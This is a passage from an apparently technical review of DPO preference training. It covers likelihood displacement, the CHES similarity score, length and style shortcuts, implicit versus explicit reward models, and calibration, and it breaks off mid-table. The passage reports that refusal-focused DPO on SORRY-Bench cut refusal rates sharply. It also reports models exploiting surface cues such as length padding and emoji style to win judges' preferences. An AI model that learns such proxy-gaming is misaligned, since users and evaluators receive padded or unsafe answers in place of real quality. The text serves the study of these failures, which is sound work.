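"No" was 16 times as probable as "Never" and is now about 43 times as probable, so the margin has grown and the loss has fallen. But "No" has lost almost half its probability, and "Yes" is now the most likely answer. The positions are invented, and the example omits the change to the unembeddings, which always favours the chosen token.

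In the general result for one-token responses, the chosen token's log probability falls faster the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_w, W_l\rangle + \sum_{z \ne w,\,l} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle$$

Here $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, and $z$ runs over all other tokens. The first term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when other tokens that already have high probability have unembeddings that point in the direction of the step.

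Razin and colleagues checked part of this on the real unembeddings. They split the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six settings, so much of each step went in directions unrelated to the chosen token. This explains how probability can end up on unrelated or opposite words, but the relative lengths of the two parts don't predict how much probability the chosen token will lose. The imbalance was greatest for Gemma-2B with "No" over "Never", where the perpendicular part measured 3.14 and the other 0.16, yet that setting had the smallest drop in the table.

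### The CHES score

Longer responses have a hidden embedding for every token position, and all of these affect the outcome. Razin and colleagues combine them into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k} h(x,\, y_{w,<k}), \quad H_l = \sum_{k} h(x,\, y_{l,<k})$$

The vector $h(x, y_{w,<k})$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the chosen response's $k$-th token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. $H_w$ is the sum of these embeddings over the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The inner product measures how closely the two sums align, and it represents how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. The squared norm represents how much training on the chosen response raises its own probability. A higher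 score means the responses are more similar, and the theory predicts more displacement.

This is the gradient entanglement condition from the previous section, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Using embeddings takes less compute, because a developer can score a whole dataset by running the model over it once, before any training.

The CHES score simplifies the exact formula, in which each product of two hidden embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. CHES sets every coefficient to 1. Razin and colleagues justify this by reporting that on average over 69% of the coefficients are positive, which still leaves many with the wrong sign. The theory also covers only the instantaneous change in log probability and treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely. The case for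 the score therefore depends mostly on how well it works in experiments.

Length strongly affects the CHES score. If every token had the same hidden embedding, with a norm of 1, a pair with 10 chosen tokens and 20 rejected ones would score 10 × 20 − 10² = 100. With the lengths swapped, the score would be 200 − 400 = −200, although the responses are equally similar. Real embeddings differ, but in Llama-3-8B over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different UltraFeedback responses are positive, so sums over longer responses behave in much the same way. A length-normalised version of CHES replaces the sums with averages, which would give zero for both pairs.

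### Training on subsets ranked by similarity

To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues scored 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback with each model. They took the 512 pairs with the lowest scores, the 512 with the highest, and 512 around each of the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. In three separate runs for each subset, they trained a fresh copy of the model for one epoch of DPO and measured how the average log probability of the chosen responses changed.

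The order of the subsets matched the prediction exactly for every model. Chosen responses lost more log probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained log probability where the scores were lowest. The order was the same on AlpacaFarm's human preferences and with IPO.

They repeated the procedure with two other measures of similarity. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which earlier work had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement. In almost every subset selected with these measures, the chosen responses gained log probability, and the few drops were small. So pairs that share most of their words may not cause displacement, while pairs with quite different wording can cause a lot.

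A comparison with length alone would have made the result easier to interpret. Razin and colleagues note that the rejected response is often longer in pairs with high scores, while the chosen response is usually longer in pairs with low scores. A long rejected response also tends to have a large total gradient, which displacement requires. Some of the score's success on these datasets may therefore come from differences in response length.

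If so, a longer chosen response makes the pair more likely to be inverted, but it also lowers the CHES score, which makes the chosen response less likely to lose probability in training.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result comes from an attempt to make chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Razin and colleagues took the 450 basic prompts of SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and removed 15 that lacked suitable reference answers. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two responses to every remaining prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to a harmful answer. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model determined which was preferred.

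Both models already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of the prompts the pair consisted of two refusals. After one epoch of DPO on about 370 prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on those prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. The training was meant only to produce refusals, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drops.

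The loss ended lower than it started, and a reward margin would have hidden the problem because on most prompts it compares two refusals. Since the DPO loss is under-specified, a model could match raters' preferences between the two refusals perfectly, and so be well calibrated on preferences, while the harmful answer outside the pair became more likely than either.

Displacement is a good explanation for pairs of two refusals, but probably not a complete one. When Razin and colleagues trained only on such pairs, refusal rates fell about as much as they had with the full dataset. Refusal rates also fell with only pairs of two harmful answers. The chosen responses in those pairs were harmful and also lost probability, which could just as easily have shifted to refusals. It is hard to tell from the theory which responses will gain probability when responses are many tokens long.

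The learning rate was also high. For each model, the researchers used the largest rate at which the loss still ended below its starting value. This was 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 50 times the rate in their other experiments. The models might have lost fewer refusals at a lower rate.

To prevent the drop in refusal rates, the researchers ranked the pairs by length-normalised CHES and trained on only the 5% with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs. Refusal rates then rose, and by more than when the researchers trained on all pairs with an added loss term for the chosen response. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

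Using only eighteen pairs also means far less training, which by itself would limit any damage, and the comparison didn't include a random 5% of the data to control for this. But less training can't explain why refusals became more common, so the model must have learned something useful from the selected pairs. This is probably because the low-scoring pairs tended to have one refusal and one harmful answer, so the verdict was about whether to refuse. Selecting such pairs directly, using the judge's labels, would be simpler than computing a similarity score, and it would be useful to know whether it works as well.

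A separate run used responses from various other models, with human-labelled refusals as the chosen responses and human-labelled harmful answers as the rejected ones. The log probability of the chosen responses rose, and refusal rates didn't drop. The learning rate was a fifth of the original run's, so the two runs aren't strictly comparable, but the result supports the same conclusion.

### How far the findings extend

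Razin and colleagues point out that developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction following, and conclude that displacement may often be benign there. Zephyr, which did well on benchmarks despite its displacement, is an example. An ordinary request has many good answers, so probability that leaves one of them can easily go to another.

Few responses to a maths problem are correct, so almost any probability that leaves a correct solution goes to a wrong one. This may be why several groups found that DPO made models worse on maths and reasoning benchmarks. Safety data have many acceptable refusals, but refusal rates still dropped, so having many good answers doesn't always prevent probability from moving to bad ones.

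They also distinguish displacement from the failure to correct rankings that Chen, Malladi and colleagues had reported a few months earlier. They write that the chosen response often remains more probable than the rejected one when displacement occurs, and it did in their own experiments. The damage to refusals therefore didn't require inverted pairs, and high ranking accuracy would not have ruled it out. Similarly, a large share of inverted pairs in a released model is not evidence that its training did this kind of harm.

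In a dataset with many prompts, the pairs can also affect each other. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that a chosen response can lose additional probability when it is also the rejected response to another prompt. Refusals are formulaic, and the same opening words could easily appear in the chosen response to one prompt and the rejected response to another, so this effect may have contributed to the fall in refusal rates.

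### Whether to discard similar pairs

Filtering out similar pairs throws away data that somebody paid to collect. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that difficult pairs are useful with a different loss. They call a pair difficult when the two responses have close ratings, so their difficult pairs aren't necessarily those with high CHES scores. Two answers can get the same rating and have nothing in common, or differ by one wrong number and get very different ratings.

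They first confirmed that DPO does poorly on these pairs. They split UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Models trained on pairs with smaller gaps had lower win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, from easiest to hardest, and then fine-tunes the model on only the chosen responses of the remaining pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning directly raises the probability of those responses, so it avoids displacement on those pairs. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

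| Training | Pairs used only for fine-tuning | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 0 | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| MixDPO, gap below 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, gap below 1 | 18,653 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, gap below 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

When the DPO stage was identical, fine-tuning on the difficult pairs also gave a better length-controlled win rate than dropping them or continuing with DPO. This is reasonable evidence that the chosen responses in close pairs are worth keeping, but the benefit depends heavily on the threshold. With the highest threshold, the method did worse than plain DPO on both measures. Even with the best threshold, it scored 16.6% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a judge model, while plain DPO scored 20.4%. Pang and colleagues nevertheless describe their gains as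 consistent.

The argument is also a partial concession, because MixDPO recovers good answers from these pairs but loses the comparison between the responses.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to train on similar pairs instead of removing them. Their method makes small random changes to the model's weights, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, and combines the results into a single update. A change that lowers the probability of both responses fails the check, even if it widens the margin. They report better length-controlled win rates on several model families, and likelihood measurements consistent with less displacement. Their similar pairs are those to which the reference model gives similar likelihoods, rather than pairs with similar embeddings or ratings,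 so these results don't show that the pairs Razin and colleagues removed would have been safe to keep.

### A similar effect in reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method common in training models to reason, samples several answers to each question instead of using fixed pairs. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave small models maths questions with eight sampled answers each, applied a single update per question from the same starting weights, and measured the change in the correct answers' log probability. It barely rose for some correct answers and fell for others. They call this "lazy likelihood displacement", a looser term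 than displacement because it includes small gains. When they removed the downward push on wrong answers, the correct ones generally gained much more. The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format, which resembles the finding about similar pairs in DPO. But a model trained without any downward push scored 1.3% lower on average, so the push also helps. For models that call tools such as search engines, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports a more serious version, in which the likelihood of correct responses falls at an accelerating rate until training collapses.

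## Tests for reliance on surface features

Suppose most of the rejected responses in a dataset open with the same stock apology. A model can lower its loss on all of these pairs by making the apology less probable, without learning anything about the rest of the answer. If three tokens in the opening each fall from a probability of 0.5 to 0.0005, the response's log probability falls by about 21. At a beta of 0.1, this produces a margin of 2.1 and an implied preference probability of 0.89, even if no other token's probability changes. Length, formatting and tone could work as cues in the same way. If DPO widens many margins like this, that would help explain how the loss can fall so far while the order of whole responses hardly changes.

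Inverted pairs fit this hypothesis but can't confirm it, because a large gap in the reference model or a longer chosen response can also produce them. Conversely, a model that had learned only to avoid the apology would still rank a pair correctly if the initial gap was small enough.

Better tests change the surface of the responses while keeping their quality the same. Researchers can match the two responses in length, paraphrase both, or edit a single feature such as the number of bullet points. They can also test the model on new data where a surface feature no longer accompanies the better response. A model that relies on that feature should then lose accuracy. Most available tests measure reward accuracy or generated text, so they provide more evidence about what the margin reflects than about which response has the higher log probability.

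### Length as a learned cue

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and on the TL;DR summaries. Chosen responses in these datasets are only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH-RLHF and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. Yet the trained models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data. Models with a lower beta produced longer answers.

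A length difference of 5% to 8% in the data became a difference of about 100% in the output. The DPO loss doesn't constrain responses outside the pairs, so it doesn't prevent a slight preference for length from growing.

To see whether the extra length did any good, Park and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The new term already lowers the loss when the chosen response is longer, so the model learns less from those pairs and more from pairs where the chosen response is shorter. The answers became much shorter, but their win rates as judged by GPT-4 rose only slightly on HH-RLHF and fell only slightly on TL;DR, and neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers as a judge, so most of the extra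 length was probably padding.

They also report a gain of close to 20% in win rate on HH-RLHF among models whose answers had the same average length. That comparison isolates the effect of regularisation less well, because the regularised models also had a lower beta, so they could move further from the reference model.

The timing of the change is also consistent with the model having learned length as a cue. In one HH-RLHF run, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, whereas it kept rising in the run with the length term. Park and colleagues suspect that models trained with ordinary DPO quickly learn to favor length and then fail to learn subtler features of good answers.

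They found a more direct link between length and reward, but it is harder to interpret. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward on the models' own answers. Some of this is probably because a trained model, on average, gives its own answers a higher log probability than the reference model does, and the implicit reward sums this advantage over all tokens. If the advantage averages 0.1 per token and beta is 0.1, a 100-token answer gets a reward of 1 and a 200-token answer gets 2, even if the model has no preference for length. The doubling of output length is therefore better evidence of such a preference.

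*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. Its modified version of DPO produced outputs 10% to 40% shorter and performed better, which suggests that ordinary DPO gives length too much weight.

Explicit reward models, which output a score directly, have the same weakness. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct the scores without retraining the models. They use local regression to estimate the typical reward for a response of a given length, then subtract this estimate from the actual reward. ("Calibration" in their title means removing a bias, not any of the three senses introduced earlier.) Across 33 explicit reward models, the correction raised the average score on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs, by 3.11 points. Models with a stronger bias towards length gained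 more. The researchers also applied the method to DPO models used as reward models.

The correction assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. If longer answers really are better on average, subtracting the length effect also removes useful information. The higher scores suggest that the correction removed more bias than information on RewardBench, but it could do the opposite on a dataset where good answers need more detail.

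### How much of the response matters

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of both responses in each pair and used what was left to train explicit reward models based on Gemma-2B and to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The table shows their results on the Skywork preference dataset. The DPO column gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 21.45% before DPO.

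| Share of each response kept | Explicit reward model: RewardBench accuracy | DPO model: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85% | 24.90% |
| First 50% | 75.88% | 25.19% |
| First 40% | 76.35% | 24.85% |
| First 33% | 70.00% | 23.51% |
| First 25% | 69.92% | 21.13% |

Training on the first half of each response worked as well as training on all of it. Qi and colleagues conclude that the features distinguishing good responses from bad ones are concentrated early, sometimes in just a few tokens. The DPO results support only the claim that these features are concentrated early, not that a few tokens can be enough, because DPO trained on the first quarter of each response did not improve on the starting model.

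The reward model's average accuracy stayed stable because large changes on different tasks cancelled out. With 40% of each response, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The rest of the response therefore contained useful information for chat. For reasoning problems, it may have made the pairs harder to learn from, perhaps because two long solutions differ in many ways unrelated to which one is correct.

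Truncation doesn't remove length as a cue either. Qi and colleagues kept a fixed percentage of each response, so the longer response was still longer after the cut.

They then measured where in an answer a DPO model differs from its reference model, using a released Llama 3 model that had gone through several rounds of DPO. The divergence between the two models' next-token predictions was highest near the beginning and shrank as the answer went on. In a further test, they generated the first part of an answer with the DPO model and the rest with the reference model. For the same total divergence, these answers earned more reward from a separate reward model than answers generated by blending the two models' predictions throughout.

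If DPO mostly changes the openings of responses, it would have trouble correcting inverted pairs among long ones, because a change in the first few dozen tokens would have to offset a gap accumulated over hundreds. DPO could still easily produce a clearly positive margin. But the divergence was measured on text that the DPO model generated, and the changes on a dataset's chosen and rejected responses could follow a different pattern.

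### Irrelevant differences between the two responses

The two responses in a pair often come from different models, each with its own habits. One may use more emojis, for example, and if it also writes better answers, emojis will predict the raters' verdict. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, studied how such differences affect DPO. They propose a score for each pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

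$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + |c| + 1}$$

The rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$ come from a separate reward model, so the numerator measures how much better the chosen response is. The denominator measures the total difference between the two responses by adding their edit distance $e$, in tokens, to the absolute value of the reference model's gap $c$. A pair scores highly if the chosen response is much better than the rejected one but otherwise similar to it.

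Huang and Goyal built five datasets from the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In three of them, both responses to a prompt came from the same model. In the other two, one came from Gemma-2-9B and the other from Mistral-7B. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Source of the two responses | How the chosen response was picked | Average edit distance | Average gap $\lvert c\rvert$ | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
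|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO (starting model) | – | – | – | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B itself | Reward model | 434 | 120 | 22.8% | 18.9% |
| Gemma only | Reward model | 370 | 85 | 24.6% | 15.9% |
| Mistral only | Reward model | 526 | 176 | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 542 | 228 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Gemma and Mistral | Always Gemma's | 542 | 228 | 10.3% | 14.9% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they contain the same texts. When the reward model picked the better response, about 70% of the chosen responses came from Gemma. When Gemma's response was always chosen, any feature that distinguished Gemma from Mistral perfectly predicted the choice. The win rate on AlpacaEval dropped by half, to below that of the starting model. Gemma's responses contained more emojis, and this difference also appeared in the trained model's output.

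This is good evidence that DPO can teach a model the style of the chosen responses along with, or instead of, their quality. It doesn't show how much of the damage the style caused, because always choosing Gemma's response also reversed the reward model's ranking on about 30% of the pairs. Those reversed labels would have hurt performance even without any difference in style. The result also depends on the benchmark, since the model trained on these labels did better on Arena-Hard than the one trained on the reward model's labels.

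Across many such datasets, the average score had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was −0.55 for the gap $|c|$ alone, −0.51 for edit distance alone, and 0.43 for the reward margin, so combining the three added little. Edit distance is also the largest part of the denominator in most of the datasets, and long responses usually need more edits, so the score may partly favor short responses.

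Huang and Goyal also used the score to choose pairs from a pool of existing responses, and report that this improved performance in every setting they tried. This result is compatible with the advice to avoid similar pairs because they cause displacement. That advice concerns pairs with high CHES scores, which don't necessarily have similar wording.

### Why token-level cues matter more for implicit rewards

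A DPO model can act as a reward model through its implicit rewards. Developers can train an explicit reward model from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss, but it computes a response's score from the hidden embedding of the whole response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this small difference makes the implicit reward model depend more on a response's exact words.

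To simplify the analysis, they assume that training leaves the hidden embeddings unchanged. Take one training step on a pair with embeddings $h_w$ and $h_l$, and consider its effect on a new response with embedding $h$. For an explicit reward model, the change in the new response's reward is proportional to

$$\langle h,\; h_w - h_l\rangle$$

A new response's reward rises if its embedding is more aligned with the chosen response's embedding than with the rejected one's. Language models tend to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so what a model learns about "yes" can also apply to "certainly".

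For an implicit reward model, the effect also depends on which tokens the responses contain. Let $v$ be a token in the chosen response, $u$ a token in the new response, and $p$ and $q$ the model's predictions at those two positions. The similarity between the embeddings at the two positions is multiplied by the coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[u = v] - p(u) - q(v) + \sum_z p(z)\,q(z)$$

where the first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. These are the same coefficients that the CHES score sets to 1. Suppose that at both positions, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and "no" 0.2. The last term is then 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the chosen token is "yes", the coefficient for another "yes" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.38. For "certainly", it is −0.3 − 0.5 + 0.38 = −0.42. Training on "yes" therefore makes "yes" more likely in similar contexts but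 takes probability away from "certainly", although the two mean nearly the same. The corresponding push on the rejected response has the opposite sign, so it can raise the reward of a bad answer that happens to use different words.

Razin and colleagues prove that when all responses are one token long, an implicit reward model learns nothing about tokens absent from its training responses. For example, training on "yes" and "no" doesn't change the unembedding of "certainly". The margin between two unseen tokens therefore stays at zero, which counts as an accuracy of 50%. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if their embeddings are well organised.

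The proof assumes fixed embeddings. Ordinary DPO changes the embeddings too, which lets words affect each other, so the mechanism needs testing on real models.

### Paraphrased and translated responses

In their first test, Razin and colleagues used statements from Persona and eight short responses they had written. The four chosen responses agreed with the statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the four rejected ones disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four small explicit reward models and four small implicit ones on 80 prompts, and both types reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the responses with paraphrases. The explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%.

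An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit reward models had the preference almost exactly backwards on the new wording. The negative coefficients could produce this reversal, but it may also have a simpler cause in the texts. Both paraphrased agreements begin "My response would be", and two of the four original disagreements begin "My judgement", while none of the original agreements begins with "My". A model that had learned to make this opening word less probable would also penalise the paraphrased agreements. That would still be reliance on a very crude token-level cue, but such a complete reversal may depend on these few hand-written sentences.

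In the second test, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs of real preference data from UltraFeedback. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase 200 test pairs and to translate them into French and Spanish. A manual check found that 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. They also tested the models on two new subjects, maths and code. The table shows average accuracy.

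| Test set | Explicit reward models | Implicit reward models |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward models were more accurate on all versions of UltraFeedback, and Razin and colleagues conclude that they are more robust to changes in wording. The drops in accuracy support this less clearly. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, while translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only about 3 for the implicit ones. The implicit models had less accuracy to lose, since they started only 15 points above chance. Paraphrasing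 removed almost half of that margin, compared with about a quarter of the explicit models' margin. But translation, which changes nearly every token, removed a smaller share of the margin for the implicit models than for the explicit ones.

Razin and colleagues argue that even the original test set changes the wording, because its responses differ from those in the training set. On this view, the 10.6-point gap on the original wording is a sign that implicit reward models rely on specific tokens. That is plausible, but any other weakness of these models would also produce such a gap.

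Models trained on 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH gave a stronger result. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit and implicit models both scored about 97%. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, which is close to guessing. Implicit models trained on chat had scored 73.7% on those pairs, so training on maths left them worse at ranking other maths solutions than training on chat did. Most of the implicit models' 97% must have come from something specific to RewardMATH. The explicit models had scored only 51.3% on the RewardBench pairs after chat training, so they may also have used a cue, if the two datasets share one that is visible in the embeddings.

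Razin and colleagues also trained a version of the implicit reward without the reference model, using the response's log probability as the reward. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are then the same. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, this version was similarly sensitive to wording, so the sensitivity doesn't come from measuring rewards relative to a reference model.

### Transfer to other preference data

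Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the same two types of reward model on a wider range of preference data. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three datasets, then tested each model on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on the held-out pairs, nearly a tie, and in more than 90% on the other datasets. The implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

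Differences in training may partly explain why the tie on familiar data became a gap of more than 10 points in the later UltraFeedback test. Lin and colleagues trained their DPO models for two epochs, while Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs for five epochs, until the loss was below 0.04. A loss that low means the models had nearly memorised their training pairs, and memorisation is likely to favour cues tied to exact wording.

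Switching to a different dataset changes the prompts, the responses and sometimes the raters. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, rated by the same people. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new responses from two Llama 3 models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The implicit reward model did worse in both. This shows that some of what it learned was specific to its training data. What failed to carry over may not have been a surface cue, though, because new responses differ in content as well as wording.

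The difference matters when developers use a reward model to label new data. In iterative DPO, the model generates new responses, a reward model picks the chosen and rejected ones, and the model trains on these pairs. One DPO model started with a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised the win rate to 13.9% with an explicit reward model, but to only 11.1% with the implicit reward.

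After training on chat, implicit rewards do well on maths and code, an exception that token-level cues don't explain. Razin and colleagues say that other factors probably matter too and leave them to future work. So implicit rewards don't always generalise worse, and the outcome depends on what changes between training and testing.

### When early or stylistic tokens carry real information

A surface feature can be a good reason to prefer a response. Qi and colleagues illustrate early signals with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The chosen response begins "9.9 is greater than 9.11" and the rejected one with the opposite. The first sentence settles which response is better, so a model that learned only from the openings would still learn about correctness. Similarly, the first words of a reply to a dangerous request often determine whether the rest is a refusal. The opening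 also shapes the rest of the response, which may be why the DPO model and its reference model make such similar predictions there.

Tone and formatting can matter in the same way. If users find numbered steps easier to follow, a model that learns to write them has learned a real preference. That preference becomes a shortcut only if the model still favors numbered steps when they don't help or are wrong.

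The truncation experiments can't distinguish these cases, because cutting off the end of a response leaves both the real information and the shortcuts in the opening. A better design would keep the opening fixed and change the quality of what follows, for example by introducing an error halfway through a solution. The experiments on length come closer to separating the cases, since the models could write much shorter answers with little or no loss in win rate. Huang and Goyal's two datasets with identical texts show that misleading labels can teach a model a style, but they don't show how often ordinary labels do this.

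Paraphrasing is the best of these tests because it changes the words but keeps the meaning. But a paraphrase can also change the tone, and raters may have preferred the original partly for its tone, in which case some loss of accuracy would be justified. This objection is much weaker for the "yes" and "certainly" experiment, where only agreement matters, and it doesn't explain why the models trained on RewardMATH did no better than chance on other maths problems.

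DPO's implicit reward can also learn more than surface features when those features don't distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues gave Pythia-1B descriptions of networks with ten points and asked for a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The chosen and rejected responses listed the same ten points, so neither length nor vocabulary distinguished the valid route. The implicit reward model identified it in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the explicit one. Yet the same model never generated a valid route itself, and both the chosen and rejected responses were still too improbable for it to write.

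## Measurements of calibration after preference training

Most of the tests in the previous section counted how often the reward margin had the right sign, but calibration also depends on the margin's size.

### Preference probabilities

*RewardUQ* compares the calibration of four types of reward model that also estimate their own uncertainty. Three output a score directly. The fourth is a DPO model that computes each implicit reward several times, with a different random part of the final embedding switched off each time, and averages the results. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B with UltraFeedback data and tested them on RewardBench. All four types had an ECE below 0.1, so DPO's implicit rewards were about as well calibrated as the explicit ones.

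This shows that implicit rewards can be reasonably well calibrated, but not that they usually are. Before the comparison, the researchers searched over training settings and kept only those with an ECE of at most 0.05 on UltraFeedback's validation pairs. Averaging several versions of the reward may also reduce extreme margins, so an ordinary DPO model could be less well calibrated.

Cautious forecasts also make a low ECE easier to reach. The smaller models' forecasts clustered around 0.5, and their more certain forecasts were slightly overconfident. Each model gave a range for every preference probability, and the observed frequencies fell outside these ranges by less than 0.01 on average. This average is hard to interpret without the width of the ranges, because a range from 0 to 1 would contain any observed frequency.

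Zephyr beta, which was not selected for calibration, finished training with a validation loss of 0.75. A calibrated model's expected loss can't exceed 0.69, whatever its accuracy, because forecasting 0.5 on every pair gives that loss and a calibrated forecast never does worse. Unless sampling error explains the excess, Zephyr beta's implied preference probabilities were therefore miscalibrated. Since most of its margins had the right sign, the problem must have been mainly overconfidence.

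*Calibrated Preference Learning* applies its framework to reward models on an RLHF benchmark and finds that calibration correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with accuracy. Some of this correlation may come from how calibration error is calculated. Suppose two models give the responses they favour an average probability of 0.9. If one is right on 85% of pairs and the other on 70%, the second has the larger calibration error only because it makes more mistakes.

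### What one verdict per pair can test

One verdict per pair is enough to test calibration across many pairs. Take 1,000 pairs on which a model gives the response it favours a probability of 0.7. If raters sided with that response in 700 of them, the model is calibrated at this level. But very different patterns of agreement among raters would give the same count:

| True share of raters who side with the model | Verdicts that match the model | Pairs on which two random raters would agree |
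|---|---|---|
| 70% on every pair | 70% | 58% |
| 90% on half of the pairs, 50% on the rest | 70% | 66% |
| 100% on 70% of the pairs, 0% on the rest | 70% | 100% |

In the second row, the model is underconfident on half of the pairs and overconfident on the other half, and the errors cancel. In the last row, the ECE is zero even though every forecast is wrong by at least 30 percentage points.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* describes the same kind of cancellation with weather forecasts. Suppose the forecast is 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow on some days, and 40%, 30% and 30% on equally many others. If it rains on 20% of the first group of days and 40% of the second, the 30% forecast for rain looks perfectly calibrated overall. A stricter definition of calibration catches this error by checking days with different complete forecasts separately. But a preference pair has only two outcomes,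 so a single number gives the complete forecast and the stricter definition adds nothing. It still averages over all pairs with the same forecast, such as 0.7.

As the last column of the table shows, a second verdict on each pair would distinguish the three cases, but only for the dataset as a whole. Estimating how raters split on a single pair takes many more votes. If 70% of raters prefer one response, an estimate from four votes has a standard error of 23 percentage points, and with 100 votes the standard error is still almost 5 points.

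Good average calibration doesn't show whether DPO's ideal solution would leave a particular pair inverted. That depends partly on how much raters agree about the pair, which can't be measured from a dataset with one verdict per pair.

### Answer probabilities on multiple-choice tests

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured answer calibration in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question, they rescaled the probabilities of the four answer letters to sum to one and used the largest as the model's confidence. The table gives results on 2,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, which together cover many academic subjects, medicine and elementary science.

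| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
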